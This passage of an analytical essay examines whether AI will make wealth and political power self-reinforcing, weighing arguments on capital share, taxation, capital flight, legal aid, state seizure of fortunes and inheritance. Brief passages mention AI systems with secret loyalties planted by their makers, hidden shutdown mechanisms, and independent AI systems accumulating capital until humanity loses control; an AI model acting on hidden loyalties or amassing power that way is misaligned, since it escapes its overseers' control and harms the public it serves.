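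The membership of the 400 also changes, so the totals show a widening gap between the top and everyone else, but not that the same people stay at the top. Drago and Laine predict that newcomers will stop reaching the top, whereas Krugman's spiral could continue even if every generation had a new set of billionaires.

AI would add to this inequality if its profits went mainly to people who already own a great deal. Krugman (2026) argues in *The New Inequality* that these people have already gained the most. He attributes the growth in inequality since about 2000 mostly to a small group's rising income from assets, and much less to educated workers earning more than others.

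In the simple growth condition, however, initial inequality doesn't affect whether a lead grows, because large and small leads change by the same percentage. Krugman's argument needs something closer to Bénabou's model, in which a more unequal society may redistribute less, so the same shock can have different effects in two countries with different levels of inequality. His account of low taxes on capital and weak competition law fits that model well. It also implies that the loop was already growing when money could only hire people. Cheap AI labour would then speed up the loop rather than start it.

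Krugman also describes a reversal, in which the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of great industrial fortunes, eventually gave way to the more equal 1950s. He says, though, that wealth is far more concentrated now than it was in the Gilded Age. He allows that AI could provoke a pushback. Criticism of the very rich was rare in politicians' fundraising emails until 2025, when it suddenly became common, according to data from the political scientist Andrew Hall.

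### The premises the view needs

The view needs one premise for each link and one about the equalising forces, and the authors defend them to very different degrees.

| Premise | The Intelligence Curse | Carvalho | 80,000 Hours | Krugman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First link: wealth buys much influence | Money buys better results in general, but politics changes least | Lobbying, patronage, persuasion and threats to cut off access | Large AI workforces and personal campaigns aimed at lawmakers | Already true through campaign spending and media ownership |
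| Second link: influence brings much wealth | The argument does not depend on it | Exemptions, public money and limits on competition | Control of governments or companies makes it easier to amass wealth | Low taxes, approved mergers and weak regulation |
| Equalising forces are too weak | Newcomers can't rise, and deliberate levelling is unlikely | State-backed firms absorb other industries, and elites no longer need workers | People can't strike effectively or see clearly what is happening | Taxes and competition law are already weak, but a backlash is possible |

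Carvalho's account of the second link is the fullest, and it depends heavily on state support for a few companies. Krugman's account depends on more ordinary policies, such as taxes and merger approvals, so it is easier to test against existing data.

The main disagreement about equalising forces is over redistribution. Drago and Laine doubt that it will reach the top of the political agenda. Hadshar expects some redistribution by default, perhaps generous within rich countries but much less so between countries. She is still worried because people who live on state payments have no work to withhold if the government stops listening to them.

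Hadshar compares this future with countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. It may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money came, or because it depends on oil less than the others do. Three rough figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the second is, AI would put more strain on democracy than oil has in Norway, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

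### Owners or governments on top

Krugman argues that private billionaires already hold the most power and that much of federal policy serves them. Some people who stand to gain from AI share part of this worry. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in January of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the outsize political influence they would bring. Amodei and the company's six other founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Donating 80% of a trillion-dollar fortune would still leave $200 billion, and donors who choose where their money goes keep some of the influence it brings.

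Carvalho expects companies and the state to merge into what he calls the AI complex, because the companies want public money and protection from spies, while the government wants control over models that could help design weapons. The complex would be even more dangerous if an authoritarian state took it over. Drago and Laine imagine companies as powerful as states, but also expect the most powerful countries to control AI. 80,000 Hours leaves the outcome open. It says companies have the most advanced systems now, but governments will probably seek more control as AI grows more capable, and might combine its development into a single project.

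Concentration would reinforce itself differently depending on whether owners or officials had more power. Owners would use money to get the policies they want. If officials had more power, they would decide which companies get contracts, chips and permits, and wealth would go to the people they favour. Private money might then buy less influence, because officials could take it away, while holding office would bring more wealth.

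This uncertainty also makes remedies harder to choose. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, asked whether safeguards would stop power from concentrating or merely change who ends up with it. Hadshar thought this was a real worry. Government oversight makes it harder for an AI company to seize power, but it also gives officials more opportunity to abuse their own power. Similarly, audits for secret loyalties in AI systems could stop a company from planting them for its own ends, but could also stop it from secretly building in a way to shut the systems down if a government tried to use them to seize power.

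## The views that it does not

A lead in wealth fades if either link in the loop is weak or the equalising forces are strong. Some people who doubt the loop think cheap AI labour will help people without money most. Others expect voters to tax the gains away, owners to share them because they need customers, or governments to take what they want from the rich.

### Help for people who could never pay for it

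A tenant being sued for unpaid rent may have only a few free evenings to prepare, while the landlord has a law firm. A familiar tactic for the richer side is to keep filing papers until the other side runs out of money. If a cheap AI model can read those papers and draft competent answers overnight, the tactic stops working. The landlord gains much less from AI, because a tenth lawyer helps less than a first one.

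Many people are in the tenant's position. According to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, debt collection lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70% of the people sued lose because they never respond. Many of these suits have no merit, and responding isn't complicated. New York even offers a tick-box form, though it asks whether the person wants to invoke "laches". A chatbot can explain, for almost nothing, that this is a defence based on the other side having waited too long to sue.

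As in the earlier worked example, the gap stays the same if AI multiplies everyone's work equally, and widens if it multiplies only the work money buys. But it narrows if AI adds the same amount of work to both sides. Suppose the tenant can put in 20 hours and the landlord pays for 200. If AI gives each side the equivalent of 400 extra hours, the landlord's advantage falls from 10:1 to about 1.4:1. This is the most realistic case for routine legal problems, because they require only a limited amount of work.

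Curl and colleagues nevertheless doubt that AI will make legal results cheaper. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's, so when both sides get AI, both may just have to do more work. Something like this may have happened when documents became digital. Better search could have cut the cost of discovery, when the two sides hand over evidence, but lawyers could also demand more documents and overwhelm each other with them. One trade association estimated that for every page shown at trial, the parties had handed over more than a thousand. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though the evidence doesn't show how much of the rise was due to digitisation.

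The law can also keep the help from reaching people. Most US states forbid anyone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's case. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help with New York's debt form and won a court order protecting this as free speech, but an appeals court threw the order out. A company offering an AI tool for the same form could face fines or criminal charges. If AI leads to many more court filings, judges will probably take longer to decide cases, which helps the side that can more easily wait.

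Debtors who lose without responding aren't in an arms race, though, because only one side is fighting. A single competent answer could change the result for them. Politics has similar cases, such as a planning objection that nobody would otherwise have written. The fights that matter most to the very rich, over tax law or mergers, already involve well-paid professionals on several sides. Cheap AI labour therefore probably disperses power most in small contests where poorer people now put up no fight, and least where the most money is at stake.

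### Why capability is not the same as power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will shift power quickly in any direction. In 2025 they published an essay comparing AI to electricity, and later restated its argument in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Before a new capability changes much, companies must turn it into products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws must adapt. In a set of slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

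One of their examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Another is that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so improving its design doesn't remove them. For example, a model might write a flawless case for a merger but have no authority to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a billionaire would gain much less from spending on AI for politics than for engineering.

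Kapoor and Narayanan have since kept to this view while acknowledging how much AI agents can do. In a post on *AI as Normal Technology* on 21 May 2026, they restated their case for slow effects on jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them, noting that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The next day, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They see no conflict between this evidence and their forecast of slow effects, because the forecast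 never relied on AI progress stalling.

But Kapoor and Narayanan also give a reason why slow adoption might not restrain the rich. They point out that an attacker who misuses AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it before causing harm. A rich donor doesn't have to wait either. A private office that answers to one person can adopt a new tool within a week, while a trade union or a town council may need years to agree on how to use it. Slow adoption would then widen the gap between them, at least for a time.

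Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. OpenAI's automated research intern is a step in that direction.

### Voters could tax the owners

Even if money buys more political influence, each adult still has one vote. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital, but they also argue that redistribution should become easier for as long as democracy lasts.

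Their main reason is that robots don't work less when their owner pays more tax, whereas voters who want high taxes today have to worry that surgeons will cut their hours and founders won't start companies. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. In the growth condition, voters could then raise d, the fraction of a lead that equalising forces remove, well above what they would risk now.

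High taxes on capital would still discourage saving, and in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, less saving means slower growth. Trammell and Patel think that anyone who wants to limit inequality should accept the slower growth.

Their argument also shows that sharing income isn't enough to share power. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, could keep people comfortable without discouraging saving. But ownership of capital could keep concentrating, along with whatever political influence it brings. To prevent that, the tax would have to take a larger fraction of larger fortunes.

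The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related case in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L. Laine argued that once everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate, so the ranking by wealth at the time of the transition will last forever. Alexander lists eight reasons for doubt. He admits that several are science fiction, including the possibility that everyone moves into virtual worlds. He also mentions that large families have historically broken up large fortunes, but he doubts this will matter much, because some of the rich will keep their fortunes whole.

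The reason he considers "pretty likely" is that governments intervene. Voters may oppose wealth taxes while they think growth depends on capitalists, but change their minds when faced with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax would only have to keep fortunes growing more slowly than the economy. If fortunes earn 10% a year and the economy grows by 8%, a 30% tax on returns leaves them growing at 7%. Even an owner who spends nothing would then lose more than a third of their share of the economy in 50 years.

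All of this assumes that voters still decide policy. People who expect concentration to reinforce itself think the wealthy will use their money to influence politicians before that money is taxed, and Trammell and Patel take that worry seriously. They also discuss a deeper version of it, which starts from the idea that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. If AI takes that power away, people might lose the vote too.

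Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, not only from being needed to produce them. AI may let more people do great damage, for instance by engineering biological weapons, so people whose labour nobody needs could still be dangerous enough to demand a say. They compare the spread of power to physical fitness. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, people went to the gym. A society could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely spread.

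A commenter on the essay who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing. The threats ordinary people could make, such as releasing a virus, mostly endanger other people, and a state that runs largely on machines has less to fear from them. If such threats did work, rulers would have every reason to reduce the danger from a free population. Police could also use AI to spot dissent before it grew. This is a serious problem for the argument, because people would need a threat that was strong enough to matter and hard for a government to take away. Strikes used to meet both conditions, since a government could not replace every worker. It's unclear what would meet them after full automation.

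### Capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel identify another obstacle to taxing capital, which applies even in a healthy democracy. Factories rarely move, but investors can put new money elsewhere, and when returns are high, new investment soon exceeds existing capital.

Suppose an investor has 100 in each of two countries and one of them raises its tax on capital. The investor leaves the existing 100 there and puts all future earnings into the other country. At a return of 5%, the total of 200 earns 10 in the first year, and the investor takes more than eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. (Trammell and Patel round this to a decade.) At a return of 100%, the first year's earnings are 200, so by the end of that year the investor has 300 in the low-tax country and still has 100 in the other. The government that raised the tax would then have months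 to notice and respond, rather than a decade.

Equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete, which makes leaving even easier. As a traditional rule of thumb, capital loses 5% to 10% of its value a year. The graphics chips used in AI lose about 30% a year, so a data centre that nobody re-equips loses about half its value in two years.

Until now, the need for workers has kept much investment in place. A factory has to be somewhere with enough people who can run it, and few tax havens have them. A factory run by robots could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or into space.

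Governments can respond together, as they have before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the US unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But the threat worked because the US economy was far larger than Switzerland's. If growth came from capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined, and punishing it would then cost any other country too much.

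Land can't be moved abroad, so it is the obvious thing to tax instead, but natural resources account for only about 5% of income worldwide, which limits what such a tax could raise. Governments could also tax owners according to where they live, wherever their machines are. Trammell and Patel note that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is, so many owners might stay and pay the tax. The tax would fail against owners willing to move, and a very large fortune makes moving easy.

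The effect is also strongest when returns are extreme and production needs almost no local people. For the next few years, data centres will need electricity, permits and construction workers, which give local governments something to bargain with.

### Owners need customers

Supermarkets, phone makers and firms that depend on advertising benefit when consumers have money, so even selfish owners might pay to sustain a middle class.

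The economist Gilles Saint-Paul models this in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025). He assumes that political power belongs to "oligarchs", each of whom owns the modern way of making one product. People buy products in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Modern production is cheap per unit but needs a skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy. When AI replaces the skilled staff, each oligarch saves their wages. But those wages also paid for luxuries, so makers of luxuries lose their market.

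An invented example shows which makers would want a tax on profits. After AI arrives, everyone earns 100 from unskilled work. Each product sells for 10 and costs 5 to make, so people buy the first ten products, and each maker earns 5 per customer. The government then takes a third of profits in tax and shares out the revenue. Everyone receives another 20 and buys twelve products. The makers of the eleventh and twelfth products, who had no customers before, together earn about 7 per customer after tax. The makers of the first ten together lose about 17 per customer, because everyone was already buying their products.

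The outcome depends on how the oligarchs settle policy among themselves. If an oligarch who makes a luxury product decides, people get AI and a basic income just large enough to afford that product. If the state can't collect enough tax to fund that income, the same oligarch would rather restrict AI so that companies have to keep employing skilled people.

If the oligarchs instead bid for a politician's favour, the makers of necessities win. In the example, they would pay up to 17 to stop the tax, and the makers of luxuries could offer only 7 to keep it. Redistribution then falls to zero and the middle class disappears. So the need for customers protects ordinary people least when the highest bidder sets policy, which is the situation people worried about the loop have in mind.

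Owners can also bid to block AI. If public pressure made heavy redistribution unavoidable once AI arrived, makers of necessities would rather block AI than pay for the redistribution. If owners value staying in business for its own sake, makers of luxuries might also bid enough to keep AI out.

Saint-Paul also assumes that there are so few oligarchs that their own spending doesn't matter. This is questionable for AI. Companies that make chips, power plants and rockets sell mostly to other companies, and an economy in which rich owners and AI-run firms bought mainly from each other could do without a mass market. Even in the best case, people in the model receive an income because it suits someone else's business, so they are better off but have no more power than before.

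### The state can take a fortune

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, was the richest person in Russia and was giving money to opposition parties. Police arrested him that October. Courts convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and the government demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos. The state company Rosneft later acquired Yukos's main oil fields. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody.

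Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, received a milder punishment. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks they had stopped the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever. Ma stayed out of public view for months and later gave up control of Ant, though he remained very rich.

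Neither man's money protected him once he crossed the government. In such a country, a rich person's influence lasts only while those in charge of the police and courts allow it, so *a* in the growth condition is close to zero for anyone who opposes them. The second link, from power to wealth, is strong. Any self-reinforcing loop starts with the state. Officials give companies and contracts to loyal people, and the proceeds pay for the police and soldiers who keep the officials in office.

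However, neither Russia nor China has courts that can restrain its rulers. Where property is secure and politicians need money for campaigns, the wealthy can influence politicians instead, as Krugman believes they do in the United States. The two cases show what a state can do when little restrains it, but not how often governments elsewhere could do the same.

AI might also make it easier for governments to seize fortunes. An oil field keeps its value when its owner goes to prison, but a software company may lose much of its value if its engineers leave. A company that ran mostly on AI labour would keep more of its value, provided the government could seize the data centres and the models before anyone copied the models abroad. Governments also have a reason to let talented founders keep some of their wealth, because they want more people like them to start companies. That reason would weaken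 if AI could do the founders' work.

Whose orders an AI system follows could matter even more than who owns it. Alexander wonders whether anyone is asking the US government to check developers' documents on how their models should behave, to see whether a model is instructed to side with its maker or with the government when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could easily change those instructions now, and that the change might have enormous consequences later.

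State power over the rich is therefore an argument against the view that the rich rule, but hardly against concentration. Yukos's oil fields went to a company the Kremlin controlled, not to the Russian public at large.

### Owning without controlling

Old fortunes face threats other than governments. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics just as the economy began to need huge investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years it was at best a minor force, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

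Millidge's explanation is that the valuable kinds of capital changed. Factories and railways grew much faster than farmland, and most of the gains went to newcomers. The old owners couldn't buy a share of everything, because many of the best new businesses started small and paid for their own growth. Landlords knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't charge industrialists the full value of the site. Even those who invested had less say than the companies' managers.

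Small losses of this kind add up. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of growth, the old owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the old owners capture less than half, which would leave them with about 3% after five rounds. This calculation overstates how fast their share falls under ordinary growth, because it treats the wealth that existed before each round as negligible. If the economy doubles in a round and the old owners get half of the new wealth, they still have 75% of the total.

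Among newcomers, Millidge worries most about independent AI systems, which could build up their own capital until humanity as a whole had lost control of the economy. But the argument also applies to today's rich, who might own the wrong assets when AI changes what is valuable.

Some readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only the families who survived as nobles and leaves out the many who lost everything to revolution or land reform.

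The other objection is harder to answer. Aristocrats lost out partly because the people who understood factories worked for themselves. If AI systems serve their owners faithfully, the owners can have the best managers and the best experts in new industries working entirely for them. This would be like aristocrats with half of the capital also having half of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The more reliably AI does what its owner wants, the weaker Millidge's argument is for expecting old fortunes to fade.

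Replacing the old rich also doesn't spread their power to more people. The industrialists who overtook the landowners became a new elite, and a few people who controlled the best AI could do the same.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can investigate. Millidge expects growth to dilute old fortunes and Laine expects it to preserve them, so it matters whether returns in an automated economy go mainly to those who already own a lot. Competition among sellers of AI also matters, since it could pass much of the gain to their customers.

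Trammell and Patel's case for redistribution assumes that voters can tax the rich even when the rich object. Saint-Paul's bidding model shows what happens if they can't. Elections and lobbying records up to November 2026 offer evidence on how often political spending defeats what a majority wants, and on whether the winners then gain more wealth than they spent. The cases of Khodorkovsky and Ma also raise the question of whether officials or owners end up with the gains.

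AI's effect on the tenant's lawsuit depends on whether it adds a similar amount of useful work to both sides or multiplies what each can already afford. Researchers can partly answer this question for politics with experiments on persuasion, but those experiments will be less useful for understanding lobbying, where access to officials may matter more than the quality of an argument.

How much rulers and owners will still need everyone else is the hardest fact to establish in advance. As long as soldiers, clerks and engineers remain necessary, people can back their votes by refusing to cooperate. Without that leverage, the power of a vote may depend on courts, habits and the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

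## Does wealth concentrate further when machines do the work?

Capital means everything people use in production besides labour, such as tools, machines, buildings and computers. Its owners can keep saving and buying more of it, but in the past this has not given them an ever larger share of what a country produces. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why. A third hammer adds little to what a carpenter can do, because the carpenter has only two hands. As hammers become more plentiful, each one earns its owner less, while carpenters become more valuable and their wages rise.

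### The brake that has worked so far

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, replied that more capital would push down returns across the whole economy. For capital's share of income to keep rising, machines would have to replace workers much more easily than most estimates suggest.

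Trammell and Patel agree with Piketty's critics about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that US firms can't easily use capital in place of labour. They also point out that most inventions save labour. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would work mainly on the robots.

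However, falling returns limit the wealth gap between owners and workers, not the gap between large and small owners. When returns fall from 6% to 4%, a billionaire and a pensioner with a few shares both lose a third of their investment income. The gap between them narrows only if the pensioner also has wages to save.

### When machines no longer need hands

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, and adding capital lowers the share of income that goes to its owners. When it is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and adding capital raises that share.

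The table applies a standard formula to an invented economy in which owners start with a third of all income. Technology stays the same, and only capital per worker changes.

| Capital per worker | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Wages, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 2 | Wages, elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 1.0 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.0 | 61% | 1.7 |
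| 100 | 0.5% | 2.2 | 83% | 4.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners who build a hundred times as many machines end up with almost no income from them. With an elasticity of 2, they end up with 83% of a much larger total income. Workers' wages quadruple in this second example, but the owners' income grows fortyfold.

A falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell argues that in the simplest models wages rise once machines can do everything people can. People and robots would still be relatively better at different things and could gain by trading, much as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero. Political influence, though, depends more on relative income. If workers could afford four times as much campaigning as before and owners forty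 times as much, workers would still lose influence relative to owners.

Trammell and Patel expect capital and labour to become gross substitutes under full automation, when plentiful machines can make every good and service, or something close enough to it. Until then, progress in AI could even raise labour's share. If people remained essential for some important goods, demand for their work would rise sharply while the price of whatever AI could do kept falling.

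Recent data don't settle whether this change has begun. The capital share in rich countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel cite a recent US figure of up to 44% for the nonfarm business sector, which covers most private firms outside agriculture. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Rognlie, which found that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and from markups, the amount by which firms price above cost, and both can raise the share without machines replacing workers. Evidence is also mixed on whether AI has displaced enough workers to show up in national figures.

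### Who owns the capital that would gain

US income before taxes and benefits has a Gini coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income went to owners of capital, income would be as unequal as wealth is now.

People at different levels of wealth own different things. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home. An ordinary house does not help make chips, robots or electricity. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, and automation would not make either much more valuable. Bare land might eventually gain value, but it accounts for little of the value of most homes, since the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

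Rich households own most company shares, which would probably gain value if machines did the work. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of US households owned 54% of the public stock that households held, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the poorer half owned 1%. An average household in the top 1% therefore held about 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for stock ownership well above 0.9, and think start-up ownership is even more unequal.

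A rise in the capital share would increase inequality even if nobody bought or sold anything. Suppose income from public companies grew from a tenth of national income to a half. If the top 1% kept 54% of the shares, their income from those shares would rise from about 5% of national income to 27%.

### Four conditions for inequality to stop growing

Inequality could jump to a higher level and stay there, or it could keep increasing. Trammell and Patel say that after full automation it would level off if everyone:

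- faced the same tax rate;
- suffered no shocks to their wealth;
- saved the same fraction of their income;
- earned the same return on their investments.

Income inequality might then settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They expect the conditions on saving and returns to fail. Rich people have historically saved a larger fraction of their income. Today wages limit how much this concentrates wealth, because someone without savings can still earn a living and start to save. If almost all income came from investments, even a small but lasting difference in saving rates would keep widening the wealth gap.

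Shocks can reduce or increase wealth concentration. Trammell and Patel mostly mean wars and reckless heirs, which break up old fortunes. But luck also creates very large fortunes, as in the coin-tossing models described earlier. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* explains wealth concentration by this kind of random growth, following a 2022 model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation also widens a gap in returns.

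### What a small difference in returns does

Suppose one family has $10 million and earns 8% a year, another has $1 million and earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the first has about $469 million and the second about $11.5 million, so the ratio between their fortunes has grown from 10 to about 41. If the returns were 30% and 20% instead, the ratio would reach 41 in about 18 years.

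The speed of concentration depends mainly on the gap between the two families' returns, not on their general level. If automation raised both returns by 20 percentage points, to 28% and 25%, the ratio of the families' wealth would take about 58 years to quadruple, slightly longer than at 8% and 5%. Faster growth therefore speeds up concentration only if large investors gain more from it than small ones.

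There are reasons to expect larger investors to earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and argued that big funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Checking an unfamiliar company costs about the same whether an investor puts in $10,000 or $10 million, so only the larger investment justifies the expense. Some of the fastest-growing firms are also private while they grow most, so most small investors can't buy shares in them during that time.

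Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in the most recent data Trammell and Patel use. They link the rise to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which lose value if a firm discloses them. Extreme inequality could push the trend further, because companies go public partly to raise money from many more people and would have little reason to if those people owned almost nothing.

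AI might also narrow the gap by helping small investors assess companies or making it cheaper to pool their savings. Trammell and Patel think the result depends on which changes faster, but doubt that small investors will ever fully catch up. Governments could help by making it easier for firms to go public or letting banks invest ordinary deposits more freely.

Long-run wealth depends on risk as well as return. An investment that triples or becomes worthless with equal probability gains 50% on average, but anyone who puts in everything each time will eventually lose it all. Putting in a quarter of one's wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 6% a round. The formula for calculating this share is called the Kelly rule. If people save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule will eventually own almost everything. Trammell and Patel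 therefore expect wealth to end up with people who start rich, save patiently, follow something like the Kelly rule and bind their heirs to do the same.

Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been able to grow faster than rich ones by importing equipment for workers who had little of it. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce stops attracting investment, and incomes stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country already has. Natural resources would help some countries, but foreigners often own them, including about half of South Africa's.

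### Will people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects people to keep wanting things because a person made them. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. About 1% do now, and the rest found jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson thinks machine-made art will make human art more valuable, and people will still want live company and shared experiences.

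Trammell and Patel reply that full automation doesn't require machines to take over every job, only to make alternatives good enough that people don't shift most of their spending to the human versions as machine products become cheap. Thompson's examples show that some human work would survive, but for labour to keep a fixed share of income, spending on that work would have to grow as fast as the economy. If incomes rose a hundredfold, people would have to spend a hundred times as much on human musicians, carers and podcasters. This could happen, since a rich person can pay a great deal for one famous singer, but most of the money might then go to a few stars.

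### Returns that fall before labour disappears

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from the premise that machines can easily replace workers to the conclusion that labour will earn nothing. A rise in capital's share of income from 30% to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%, which requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people or that capital keep growing without limit. People will only keep adding capital while its return covers depreciation, the loss in value as machines wear out or become outdated, plus the 3% to 5% that savers want for delaying their spending.

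AI hardware loses value quickly. If it depreciates by 30% a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% of its price a year to cover both, however many machines already exist. Once new machines would earn less than that, owners stop adding to the total.

The economy in the table with an elasticity of 2 shows how much depreciation matters. Its return on capital falls as machines accumulate but never drops below a third of its starting level. If the return starts at 60%, it stays above 20%. If depreciation is 10% and savers want 4% after depreciation, machines need to earn only 14%, so capital grows forever and the labour share falls towards zero. If depreciation is 30%, machines need to earn 34%, so capital stops growing at about eight times its starting level, and owners then receive 59% of income.

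Albrecht has identified a real gap in the argument, but machines often become outdated because newer ones do more for the same money, which also makes investing more attractive. He accepts that either effect could be stronger. Even a capital share of 59% would mean a large transfer from workers to owners, and the richest owners' wealth could still grow faster than other owners' if they earned better returns. If Albrecht is right, the main difference is that people without capital would still earn a wage they could live on and save from.

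He also questions taxing capital as a remedy. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, the tax makes them invest less until returns rise again, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. Even a worldwide tax would have this effect, because people can always spend their money instead of saving it.

### Land, energy and scarce computing

Physical limits could slow the growth of machine labour. According to an article on AI and comparative advantage from the economics website Econlib, the smallest possible transistor gate is about the width of a carbon atom, which leaves room for roughly a 140-fold improvement in chip density. Data centres also need land and electricity, and demand for computing rises as it gets cheaper.

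Scarce computing would protect human jobs because its owners would save it for the most valuable uses. If an hour on a group of chips earns $100 designing drugs, nobody will use it for work a bookkeeper does for $20. But this protection lasts only as long as the shortage. If owners built so many chips that an extra hour earned only $5 elsewhere, it would be worth replacing the bookkeeper.

A shortage of land or energy wouldn't necessarily help workers either, because it could move income from the owners of machines to the owners of land and power stations. Natural resources receive only a small share of world income today, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories one day fill the planet, and wealth would then depend on who owned the land.

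### Newcomers, heirs and generosity

New companies have often reduced the advantage of inherited wealth, because founders and early employees keep part of what they create. Trammell and Patel agree that this limits inequality between generations, though it also creates large fortunes within each one. Like Drago and Laine, they expect this to end once AI can do the founders' work. Before then, a boom in AI start-ups could make many new people rich, as Millidge's account of the industrialists would suggest.

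Owners can also spend their fortunes or give them away. In the example with returns of 8% and 5%, the richer family's wealth would no longer grow faster if the family spent 3% of it each year. With returns of 30% and 20%, the family would have to spend 10%. For a billionaire, that is $100 million in the first year and more each year after. Ordinary luxury would hardly be enough, though giving money away or dividing it among many heirs might be.

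Families already use trusts to stop heirs from spending too fast, and AI could make such restrictions easier to enforce. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. US law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 30% would still grow by about a quarter annually. The money would no longer pay for personal luxuries, but the people who ran the foundation would decide where it went.

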